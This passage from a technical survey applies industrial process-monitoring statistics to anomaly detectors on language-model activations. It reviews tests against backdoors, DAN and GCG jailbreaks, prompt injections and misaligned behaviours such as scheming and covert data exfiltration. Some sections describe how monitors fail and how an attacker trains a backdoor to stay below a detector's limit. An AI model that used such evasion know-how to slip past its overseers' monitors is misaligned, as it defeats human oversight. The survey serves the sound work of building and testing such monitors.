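Shrinkage halves the faulty reading's score but still detects the fault. The diagonal version misses it because it ignores that the thermometers normally agree. Projection also misses it unless the engineer charts SPE as well. With only 200 prompts, the SPE limit must be set on separate harmless prompts, because the original ones contain no information about normal variation in the 3,897 missing directions. Shrinkage substitutes a guess by giving all of those directions the same variance.

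Losing the correlations may matter little in practice. When Talur and colleagues had only five examples of each kind of request, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94 on one data set and from 0.77 to 0.90 on another. The diagonal version came within 0.01 of shrinkage on all four data sets. With 1,500 examples, about twice the number of dimensions, the plain covariance did as well as either.

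Projection looks promising for activations because most of their variation lies in few directions. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) reports an effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation, of 43 to 182 in models with 2,880 or 4,096 dimensions. The degree of concentration depends heavily on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas Llama-3-8B needs hundreds. Qwen's variance is so concentrated because a few of its activation values reach around 8,000, while Llama's largest are 30 to 40. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes these "massive activations" as a recurring feature of intermediate layers, confined to a small number of channels. Without standardisation, the first components could mainly capture those channels.

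High variance also does not make a direction useful for detecting faults. A fault may lie in a direction that the projection discards, or in one where normal data already vary widely and the Mahalanobis distance scales the fault down. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) analyses the second problem and finds limits to how well shrinkage can correct it. Robinson and Latimer's more flexible version of shrinkage, which adjusts each direction separately, improved detection by up to 50% over leading alternatives at a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. But their main results require more samples than dimensions and data with light tails.

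### Normal distributions, and limits that do without them

*DartQuant* (2025) examined 1,000 activation samples from each of several language models and found heavy tails (extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution), with a shape close to the Laplace distribution. *Expected Attention* (2025) found activations that were close to normal apart from a few extreme outliers. The two papers may have measured activations at different points. *Expected Attention* cites earlier work in which activations were roughly normal on entering a layer's main components and roughly Laplacian inside them.

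A Laplace distribution has 1.4% of its values beyond three standard deviations, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution, so a 3-sigma chart gives a false alarm every 70 readings on average instead of every 370. *Beyond Sparse Weights* found lighter tails than a Laplace distribution's, with a median excess kurtosis of up to 0.55 (it is 0 for a normal distribution and 3 for a Laplace). Tails of that weight can still double the false alarm rate.

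An engineer can avoid the question by taking the limit from a second set of normal data, as Rato and Reis did. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% target, an empirical quantile limit of this kind is the tenth-highest score, and any new input that scores above it raises an alarm. Conformal calibration turns the same idea into a guarantee. For a new input with score *s* and *n* calibration scores, it computes

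p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1),

and raises an alarm if *p* is at most the intended false alarm rate. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally probable. A new harmless input is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks, so its chance of being in the top ten is 10/1,001, or just under 1%. The scores can have any distribution.

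This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, as *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) stresses. The rate for any one set follows a beta distribution. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the realised rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine sets in ten, and it exceeds 1% for almost half of them. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a method for finding a stricter threshold that keeps the rate within the target with a chosen probability. In this example, moving the limit from the tenth-highest score to the sixth gives 90% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%, but the detector then misses more faults. Very low rates need more data. With 200 calibration prompts, the smallest possible *p* is 1/201, so an engineer who wants a 0.1% false alarm rate cannot raise any alarms.

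A distribution-free limit can fail badly when the reference data differ from the data in use, as an early test on neural networks shows. Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2023), in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, trained an image classifier on ten classes and monitored the 16 numbers in its last hidden layer. Their chart ranked each new image by how central it was among reference images of the class the network had predicted, and raised an alarm if the image fell in the outermost 5%.

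| Reference images per class | Intended false alarm rate | Alarms on new images of familiar classes | Detection of unfamiliar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 47–54% | 89–93% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 39–46% | 84–90% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 30–37% | 73–83% |

The ranges cover the different measures of centrality that Malinovskaya and colleagues tried. Part of the excess came from images that the network had misclassified, about 90% of which raised alarms. But even with 4,000 reference images per class, the chart flagged 25% to 32% of correctly classified images. The choice of reference images is probably one cause. They were the training images that the network classified most confidently, so they were more typical than the images being monitored. A larger reference set had to include less typical images, which would explain why false alarms fell as the set grew.

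Control limits designed to make false alarms very rare can produce far more of them than intended, even when the data source has not changed. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) studies a chart that detects when a predictive model no longer fits its data. The chart tracks a running average of gradients, which show how each new observation would change the model's parameters. An earlier method fitted the model on half of the data and used the other half to set the limit. For an intended false alarm rate of 0.001, the actual rate exceeded 0.06 in one simulation and was nearly 100 times too high in another. With 1,000 observations in the second half, the top 0.1% is a single value. Wu and Apley estimate that the earlier method needs at least 10,000.

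Their repair uses the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one:

1. Draw a sample of the same size from the training data, with replacement, and refit the model to it.
2. Treat the observations that this draw left out, about 37% of the total, as future data, and simulate many monitoring runs from them.
3. Repeat with new draws, pool the runs, and set the limit at each time step so that 0.1% of the simulated values exceed it.

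The left-out observations are a small pool, so the simulated averages vary too much. By Wu and Apley's formula, the excess in their first example settles at about 25% of the variance, and they remove it by scaling before they set the limit. Otherwise the limit would be far too high and the chart would miss faults. The corrected limit kept the false alarm rate close to 0.001 in both simulations. An engineer adapting the method to activations would refit the monitor's mean, covariance or probe, not the language model. The correction still requires independent observations, and successive tokens are not independent.

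### Independent readings

A token's activation resembles those of the tokens before it, because text stays on topic. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found that the correlation between activations decreases slowly as the tokens get farther apart, especially in deeper layers. They attribute this to abstract features, such as topic, that stay active over long stretches of text. Removing the most persistent features reduced the correlation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found that features last longer in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

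Correlation between readings reduces the information in a reference set. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.7 that decays geometrically with distance, 1,000 readings estimate the mean only about as precisely as 176 independent ones. Recording 100 tokens from each of 200 prompts gives 20,000 activations, enough for S to have an inverse, but they still come from only 200 texts.

Correlation over time also raises the false alarm rate. In *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T² chart*, Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025) simulated a T² chart designed for independent readings, with a run length of 370 between false alarms. The run length dropped sharply as they added correlation. Suppose, for example, that each point on a two-sensor chart averages three successive readings, and each reading has a correlation of 0.7 with the one before. The variance of the averages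 is then 2.26 times what the engineer expects, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.27% to 7.3%, or one false alarm in about 14 points.

Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues restore the intended rate by modelling how each reading depends on earlier ones and including that dependence in the covariance matrix. Detection is still slow because correlated readings carry less information. With three sensors, a shift of one standard deviation of the random part of each reading takes about 3 samples to detect when readings are independent and about 36 when their correlation is 0.7.

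The usual alternative is to chart prediction errors, as Rato and Reis did for the Tennessee Eastman plant. In one comparison, charting errors took 228 samples to detect a shift that the other method detected in 95. Detection can be slow because once a shift has lasted more than one reading, the prediction includes most of it. With a correlation of 0.7 between successive readings, only 30% of the shift remains in the error.

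Neither method transfers easily to whole activations. A model that predicts one 4,096-number activation from the previous one has about 16.8 million coefficients. It is more practical to reduce each prompt or conversation to a single score, such as its highest or average token score, and to calibrate on whole conversations. Scores from different users are much closer to independent, although one person may send many similar requests. The monitor can still raise an alarm partway through a conversation if it tracks the highest score so far.

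### One false alarm rate for many layers

Testing each layer separately produces more false alarms, just as charting each sensor separately does in a plant. With 32 layers each tested at a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless input is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27%, if the layers are independent. If they always raised alarms together, it would be 1%. The true figure is probably in between, since each layer builds on the output of the one before. Testing every token raises the chance further, to over 99% for 500 independent tokens at 1% each.

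The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the intended false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Testing each of the 32 layers at about 0.03% keeps the overall rate at or below 1%, however the layers are related. But conformal limits that strict require at least 3,199 calibration prompts. If the layers are closely related, the correction is also stricter than necessary, so more faults go undetected.

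*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats the choice among many scores as a multiple testing problem. One standard technique is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which can also raise an alarm when several scores are moderately unusual. At an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, it would do so if 16 of the 32 layers had *p* values of 0.5% or less, even if none of them passed Bonferroni's test.

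An engineer can also put the layers' scores on a common scale, take the highest score for each prompt, and calibrate that single number. This accounts for the relations between layers automatically, and 1,000 prompts are enough for a 1% limit.

### A normal state that stays the same

Activations do not have one stable normal state, even within a single harmless text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) found that the number of dimensions needed to describe activations grows steadily as a text goes on, and that their correlations with earlier tokens depend on position. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. A limit set on short prompts may therefore be wrong for long ones. Separate limits for different lengths would help if each has enough reference data.

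Changes in traffic are harder to plan for, and they void the conformal guarantee, which requires new inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration set. Suppose a limit gives 1% false alarms on existing traffic, and a new customer then supplies 10% of requests, 20% of which trigger false alarms. The overall false alarm rate nearly triples, to 2.9%, and the new customer accounts for more than two-thirds of the false alarms.

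The engineer can give each large customer or type of task its own reference set, or recalibrate regularly on recent traffic. Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for setting each control limit. Recalibration adapts to harmless change, but it also adapts to a fault that grows slowly enough to enter the reference set before the monitor detects it.

### A clean reference set, and faults that do not react

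Real traffic contains some attacks, and an engineer who collects it as reference data may not notice them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reference prompts are jailbreaks that score higher than every harmless prompt. A limit set at the tenth-highest score falls in the middle of the jailbreaks' scores, so the monitor raises few false alarms but misses about half of future attacks of the same kind.

Screening the reference set can remove such attacks. But a rule that drops the strangest inputs also drops unusual harmless ones, which lowers the limit and brings back the false alarms that Malinovskaya and colleagues saw. A person or a second model can instead read the high-scoring prompts and remove only the harmful ones. This takes more work and catches only faults that are visible in the text.

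Even a clean reference set determines only the false alarm rate. To estimate the detection rate, an engineer needs examples of faults, and the estimate holds only while real faults resemble those examples. Attackers can look for wordings that score below the limit. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) also found in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* that language models can partly control their own activations, which a plant cannot do with its sensor readings.

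## Laboratory tests on jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors

Researchers usually test an anomaly score by estimating normal operation from harmless prompts, setting a limit on the score, and then giving the model attacks they have chosen. Because they know which prompts are attacks, they can count misses and false alarms, much as engineers do when they switch on a fault in the Tennessee Eastman simulator.

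### A chart of the changes between layers

The closest counterpart to a plant's multivariate chart is Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), the method in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. LCF reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its reply. An engineer calibrates it on 200 clean prompts in four steps:

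1. Subtract each layer's activation from the next one's, δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ. In Llama-3-8B this gives 32 differences of 4,096 numbers each.
2. Standardise every number by its mean and standard deviation over the clean prompts, and take the length of the result, sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ)/σₗ‖. This is a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, with one score per layer.
3. Standardise the layer scores, giving a vector *z*, and combine them as D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)). Here P is the inverse of their covariance matrix after shrinkage.
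4. Score each clean prompt again with the combining step refitted on the other 199, and set the limit so that 10% of these scores exceed it.

This order of steps works despite the shortage of data, because 200 prompts are enough to estimate a covariance matrix of 32 layer scores. The drawback is that step 2 leaves out correlations within a layer. The calculation slows the model by less than 0.1%.

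The limit produced more false alarms than the intended 10%. In the backdoor tests, the mean rate ranged from 12.5% on Llama-3-8B to 15.7% on Qwen2.5-14B. The paper attributes the excess to chance variation in a sample of 200, but 53 of the 56 models tested came out above 10%, and chance alone should have put about half of them below it. The rates were also too high in separate tests on jailbreaks (13% to 22%) and prompt injections (13% to 19%).

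A more likely cause is the familiar Phase I bias. Step 4 leaves each prompt out of the combining step only, so the prompt still influences the means and standard deviations in step 2. Setting the limit from a second batch of clean prompts, as Rato and Reis did, would remove this bias.

Even the intended false-alarm rate of 10% is ten times the rate that Rato and Reis allowed. LCF withholds the reply when it raises an alarm, so at 15% roughly one ordinary request in seven gets no answer. A stricter limit would block fewer ordinary requests but let more attacks through.

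### Backdoors

For the backdoor tests, the researchers fine-tuned four open models on poisoned data, using two hidden behaviours (insulting the user and refusing an ordinary request) and seven kinds of trigger, which made 56 backdoored models. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that got past LCF, first for the insult backdoor and then for the refusal one.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
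|---|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up word | 0 / 12 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| An opening phrase about OpenAI | 0.5 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0 |
| A statement of the current year | 0 / 5.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0.5 |
| Several triggers together | 0 / 30 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 |
| One of several triggers, at random | 77 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 0 / 2.5 | 77.5 / 0 |
| An unusual sentence structure | 4.5 / 0.5 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 | 1.5 / 0.5 |
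| An archaic style | 0.5 / 1.1 | 0 / 1.1 | 0 / 3.8 | 1.6 / 2.7 |

In the paper's headline averages, LCF missed 0.7% of triggered prompts on Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% on Llama-3-8B. The averages for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B exclude the models on which LCF missed about 77% of triggered prompts. Including those models raises the averages to 6.8% and 9.4%, respectively.

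The paper excludes the two models as corrupted because they gave backdoor-style answers even to clean prompts, so its headline averages cover only backdoors that stay dormant during calibration. In the excluded models, the reference set already contained the fault, which made triggered prompts look normal. Their false alarm rates were 11.5% and 14.5%, in line with the other models, so an operator watching the chart would have had no sign that it was failing. Reading some of the models' ordinary replies would have revealed the problem.

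Combining all the layers improved detection in some tests and worsened it in others. On the Llama model with several triggers and the refusal backdoor, a version of LCF that used only one late layer missed 0.5% of triggered prompts, while the full version missed 30%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer version missed 14.2% on average and the full version 0.9%. The best layer varies with the model and the attack, so an engineer who does not know the attack cannot choose the best layer in advance.

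These tests also don't establish whether LCF detects the backdoor or only the unusual wording of its trigger. A made-up word or an archaic style could raise the score even in a model without the backdoor. Running the same triggered prompts through such a model would show how much of the score comes from the wording alone.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The jailbreak tests use the original models, which have no backdoor, and three kinds of attack. DAN prompts (short for "do anything now") tell the model to play an AI without rules. GCG prompts add a string of gibberish that an algorithm has optimised to defeat refusals. The third kind asks more gently for compliance as part of a creative exercise. The tests also include harmful requests with no attack, as a control. The table gives the percentage of each type of prompt that LCF flagged.

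| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GCG | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Gentle role-play | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Harmful request, no attack | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
| Harmless prompts (false alarms) | 13 | 16.5 | 17 | 22 |

The test included only 50 DAN prompts and 50 role-play prompts, so a detector that caught all 50 of either type could still have a true miss rate of up to about 6% for that type.

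On Llama-3-8B, LCF flagged plain harmful requests only about twice as often as harmless ones, so on this model it mostly detects how a jailbreak disguises the request, not the harmful request itself. This may be acceptable, since a well-trained model already refuses most direct requests. But an alarm then indicates an unusual prompt, which may not be dangerous.

On Qwen2.5-14B, LCF flagged 92% of plain harmful requests. The paper attributes this to the larger model representing harmful content more distinctly. The 200 clean prompts may also rarely cover subjects such as fraud and hacking, in which case LCF would flag a harmless question about fraud prevention just as readily. The control cannot distinguish between these explanations because it includes no harmless prompts on the same subjects.

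The prompt injection tests used 100 emails and 100 programming questions from a public benchmark, each in three versions: clean, with an injected instruction to do some other task, and with injected malicious code. LCF detected every injected instruction on all four models. It also detected all the malicious code in emails, where code is out of place. In programming questions, it detected 43% of the malicious code on Llama-3-8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2-9B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. In one of the misses on Llama, the injected code lowered the score from 4.24 to 3.65, further below the limit of 5.57.

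The perfect results probably overstate how well the method works. In the published examples, each injection begins with a label in capitals marking it as an instruction to the assistant, which a real attacker would have no reason to include. LCF also needed separate calibration on emails and on programming questions, because a reference set of general instructions did not transfer to either. It uses the same formula for every kind of attack, but the reference set and the limit vary.

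### An attacker who knows the monitor

Someone who plants a backdoor can also train it to stay below the limit. The LCF paper simulates an attacker who knows the whole method and adds to the training objective a penalty proportional to the score D on triggered prompts. It tests this attack with three triggers on Llama-3-8B's insult backdoor.

| Weight of the penalty | Made-up word | Current year | Opening phrase |
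|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% missed | 0% missed | 0% missed |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 4% | 76.5% |

The single-layer version did much worse. At a weight of 2, it missed 97% of prompts with the made-up word and 98.5% of those with the current year. Combining the layers evidently makes evasion harder, since the attacker has to avoid detection at every layer at once. But the miss rate for the opening phrase rose from 0% to 76.5% between one setting and the next, and an attacker can try many settings and keep the best. The experiments did not include a similar test for jailbreaks or prompt injections, where the attacker would search for wording instead of retraining the model.

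### Models that follow a faulty rule

These backdoors produce crude behaviour that anyone would notice. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022 to catch subtler failures. A capable model may give an answer that looks fine to its supervisors but reach it in a way they do not know about. Christiano suggested flagging cases where the internal process is unusual, without first having to understand it.

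EleutherAI, a research group, built a test for this idea in 2023. It fine-tuned "quirky" models that answered correctly when the prompt named Alice and followed a fixed but unreliable rule when it named Bob. A simple detector trained only on Alice prompts reached an average AUROC of 0.95. However, a detector could succeed just by detecting which name was in the prompt.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the task harder. It used 16 names for the accurate character and 16 for the unreliable one. The reference set contained easy questions with four of the accurate names, and the test contained hard questions with names that were not in the reference set. The normal test prompts therefore also differed from the reference set, so the test included benign drift.

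The researchers compared online and offline detectors. An online detector scores each prompt as it arrives, using only the reference set. An offline detector also uses the whole batch of unlabeled test prompts, so it can find directions in which the batch varies more than the reference set does. On Mistral 7B, the best offline detector averaged an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the online Mahalanobis distance. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.79 and 0.74. The offline advantage may not carry over to real traffic, because faulty prompts were common in the test batches and a rare fault would add little variation to detect.

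Results varied far more between tasks than between detectors. The next table gives the average AUROC across all detectors, with the best single result in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Is a city larger than a given size? | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
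| Is a text positive or negative? | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

No detector worked across all the tasks and both models. On the city question, detection was nearly perfect on Mistral and close to chance on Llama, although both models had learned the faulty rule, so a result on one model is weak evidence for another. The bracketed figures are optimistic because the researchers could identify the best detector only after seeing the labelled faults.

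Combining detectors would not have helped much. Scores based on activations were highly correlated across tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97 between the Mahalanobis distance and a method that compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours. Detectors that estimate how much each part of the model influences the answer were less correlated, at 0.60, but adding them to the activation scores did not improve the average.

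A simple measure of separation explains much of the pattern. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the average activations of the two characters by the total variance. No detector did well where this ratio was below 1%, and few did badly where it was above 10%. Detection therefore depended mainly on how far the faulty rule moved the activations, and less on the choice of statistic.

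A high AUROC did not always indicate a fault, either. Mistral hardly learned the faulty rule for modular addition, yet the detectors averaged 0.88 on that task by separating two groups of names whose answers barely differed. On the other tasks, the detectors did about as well when both characters gave the same answer as when they disagreed. That is a success for Christiano's purpose, since the process differed even though the answer did not, but many of those alarms would be false for an operator who wants to stop bad answers.

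### SPE under another name

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) presents FrameShield, a jailbreak detector that is close to a pure SPE chart. FrameShield targets fluent prompts that keep a harmful goal but present it differently, for example as a scene in a film script.

FrameShield first passes the activation through a small neural network trained to separate a prompt's goal from its framing, and keeps the framing part. It then fits principal components to the framing of about 1,200 harmless prompts, retains enough of them to explain 80% of the variance, and scores a new prompt by what is left over. In the notation of the plant charts, with *t*ᵢ for the prompt's score along component *i* and λᵢ for that component's normal variance, the two statistics are

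SPE = Σ tᵢ² over the discarded components,

FrameShield = Σ tᵢ²/λᵢ over the discarded components.

The only difference from SPE is the division by λᵢ, which gives a small movement in a direction that normally varies little as much weight as a large movement in one that varies a lot. The division also simplifies the limit, because the score follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per discarded component if the reference data are normally distributed. Farzam and colleagues set the limit at the 95th percentile of that distribution, which should give a false alarm rate of 5%.

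They report accuracy and F1, a score that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. If the share of harmful prompts in the test is known, these two figures determine the false alarm rate. Only a share near one half fits the published figures for all eight models. At one half, the figures imply the following false alarm rates for the version that reads the last layer.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Implied detection rate | Implied false alarm rate |
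|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.79 | about 68% | about 4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.75 | about 99% | about 65% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.70 | about 98% | about 82% |

The same theoretical limit thus gave roughly the intended false-alarm rate on one model but flagged most harmless prompts on another. Tamura and Tsujita's formula-based limits failed in the same way. Setting the limit on fresh harmless prompts would have controlled the false alarms here, but it would also have reduced detection somewhat.

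A second version of FrameShield chooses the layer that best separates 125 harmful prompts from 125 harmless ones. Its accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.94, and it beat JBShield, an earlier detector based on activations, on all eight models. But this choice of layer requires examples of the fault. When the researchers tested this version on kinds of harmful goal kept out of the calibration data, its accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B but rose on three other models.

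### Small changes in a large activation

Whether T² or SPE can detect a jailbreak depends on how the jailbreak changes the activations. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared the average length of the activation vectors at each layer and token position for jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The averages looked broadly alike, especially in Llama and Mistral models, but differed consistently at particular layers and positions. They concluded that jailbreaks make "subtle, structured changes" and do not disrupt the model's processing as a whole.

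A change confined to one direction is hard for a broad statistic to detect. Suppose an attack moves a 4,096-number activation by five standard deviations in one direction and leaves the other directions unchanged. If the data are normally distributed, the covariance is known and the false alarm rate is 1%, the chance of detection depends on how many directions the statistic covers.

| Directions covered, including the right one | Detection rate |
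|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 72% |
| 4,096 | 2% |

When T² includes all 4,096 directions, its normal average is more than 200 below the limit, and the attack adds only 25. SPE has the same problem when it covers thousands of discarded directions. It also does not divide by the variance, so a shift of five standard deviations in a low-variance direction can be hidden by normal variation in a high-variance one.

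The evidence for small changes is limited. An activation can change direction a lot without changing length, and averaging over many prompts hides changes that differ from one prompt to the next. Some attacks scored far from normal under LCF, which rescales every number. On Llama-3-8B, one injected email scored 19.0, compared with 3.5 for the clean version and a limit of 5.2. Kadali and Papalexakis also used mostly role-play and rule-breaking instructions, and no optimised attacks such as GCG.

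### Detectors trained on labelled attacks

A detector that has seen examples of an attack can learn which few directions matter. LLMScan, a method from 2025, skips each layer and replaces individual tokens in turn, records how the model's output and attention change, and trains a small classifier on those measurements. The LCF researchers ran LCF and LLMScan on the same jailbreak data. The table gives the AUROC for the two models where the gap between the methods was widest and narrowest.

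| Prompts | Llama-3-8B: LCF | Llama-3-8B: LLMScan | Qwen2.5-14B: LCF | Qwen2.5-14B: LLMScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Gentle role-play | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Harmful request, no attack | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The last row matters most for the anomaly score. Llama's internal computation differs between plain harmful requests and the harmless prompts, and LCF mostly misses the difference. LLMScan is slow, however, because it runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, which took between 4.7 and 25 seconds depending on the hardware.

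The comparison also favours LLMScan, because the researchers trained a separate classifier for each model and attack and tested it on other prompts of the same kind. Hidden-state forensics, the method of *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also needs labelled examples for each family of threat, which an operator facing a new kind of attack does not have.

It is fairer to train a classifier on some attacks and test it on another. The LCF paper reports such a test, using the layer scores from the backdoored Llama models. The best classifier missed 5.6% of triggered prompts on average, against 9.4% for LCF, so training on some backdoors helped it detect another. However, the held-out attacks were not very different from the training attacks, since they all came from the same benchmark and led to one of the same two behaviours.

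Kadali and Papalexakis tried to block jailbreaks as well as detect them. They trained classifiers on labelled prompts to find the layers where a jailbreak showed most strongly, then skipped those layers while the model was answering. On a Llama model with its safety training removed, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and spoiled 6 of 100 harmless replies. Most of the 22 failures were prompts that reinforced a persona throughout. Garbled output counted as stopping a jailbreak, so the model did not necessarily give a proper refusal in all 78 cases.

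### Differences between models

Several of these tests had weak results on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. LCF did worst on Llama-3-8B, and Johnston and colleagues found Llama 3.1 8B harder to monitor than Mistral 7B. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) offers evidence that less information can be read from some models' activations than from others'.

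Carmichael studied ordinary prediction errors, not attacks, by training linear probes to detect when a model was predicting the next token badly. Carmichael then removed the part of each probe's signal that could be explained by the model's confidence or the activation's length. This removed an average of 60% of the signal across 14 models, so much of what the probes appeared to detect inside the model was also available from its output.

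The remaining correlation depended on the model's design. In Pythia, a family of models that share a training recipe, it was about 0.10 in three versions with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, below the study's detection limit of 0.15. Six other versions scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Size does not explain the difference, since the three weak versions varied 3.5-fold in their number of parameters. In one of the weak versions, the signal was present early in training and then disappeared while the model's predictions kept improving. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and dimensions but gave different results, so design is not the only influence.

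If the same holds for attacks, a company's choice of model also affects how well it can monitor that model. The results on attacks only partly support this. LLMScan separated jailbreaks almost perfectly on Llama-3-8B, and FrameShield's last-layer version had its highest accuracy on the same model, so the model does contain the information needed for detection. Models may differ in how easily that information can be detected with a particular statistic.

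### From planted faults to real ones

Planted faults can show that two sets of activations are separable, and they let researchers rank methods on the same data. A ranking is fair only if the methods have the same false alarm rate. In the LCF paper's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, LCF missed 0.9% of triggered prompts, while CleanGen, which checks each token against a trusted copy of the model, missed 3.7%. But LCF blocked 15.2% of clean prompts to achieve this, while CleanGen garbled 3.6% of clean replies. Equalising the false alarm rates might narrow the gap or reverse it.

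The detection and false alarm rates do not transfer to real traffic, where attacks are rare and harmless prompts are far more varied than a benchmark's. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and a monitor catches 99% of attacks but also flags 15% of harmless prompts, only about one alarm in 150 is a real attack. Even this figure holds only if every customer's harmless prompts trigger false alarms at the rate measured on a few hundred benchmark prompts.

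Tests with chosen faults also cannot measure how a monitor would handle a fault that nobody thought to plant. After LCF had detected backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections with one formula, its designers tested whether it could predict wrong answers to 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58 on the three models, little better than guessing. The wording of such questions is not unusual, and LCF computes its score before the model begins to answer.

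## Tests on unfamiliar but harmless traffic

An anomaly score rises for unfamiliar inputs, whether or not they are harmful. Most laboratory tests barely measure the resulting false alarms because they take their harmless prompts for calibration and testing from the same source.

### The MOOD benchmark

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested both sides of the problem with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). It tests whether a monitor can catch a type of failure that was not in its training data. Existing safety classifiers are hard to test this way because their developers have trained them on almost every known failure. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on 85,164 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, that left out seven types of failure, and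 then used those seven types as the test.

The classifier is a language model fine-tuned to give a whole conversation one score for how unsafe it is. To this score the researchers added a Mahalanobis distance, computed from the classifier's activation at the last token, with the safe training conversations as the reference set:

combined score = classifier score + λ × distance.

They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they did not use the held-out failures for tuning. They then set each monitor's limit so that 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, about 22, raised a false alarm. The table gives the detection rates for classifiers built on Gemma 2 9B.

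| Type of failure | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Inventing tools or hiding tool errors | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Secret use of tools, such as emailing out user data | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming (reasoning that plans harm and how to hide it) | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Replies that try to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
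| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Mean of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% |

The published means include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven held-out failures alone, the mean rises from 31.3% to 38.1%. The distance helped with all seven and raised the published mean on all six base models, by between 2.6 and 7.6 percentage points. But the largest gain was on jailbreaks, whose wording is often odd. The combined monitor still missed more than 90% of the conversations with deceptive tool use or insecure code.

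The result for insecure code is surprising because programming tasks look nothing like the chat in the training set. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training. A classifier that has learned only to separate safe from unsafe chat may place unfamiliar material close to one or the other.

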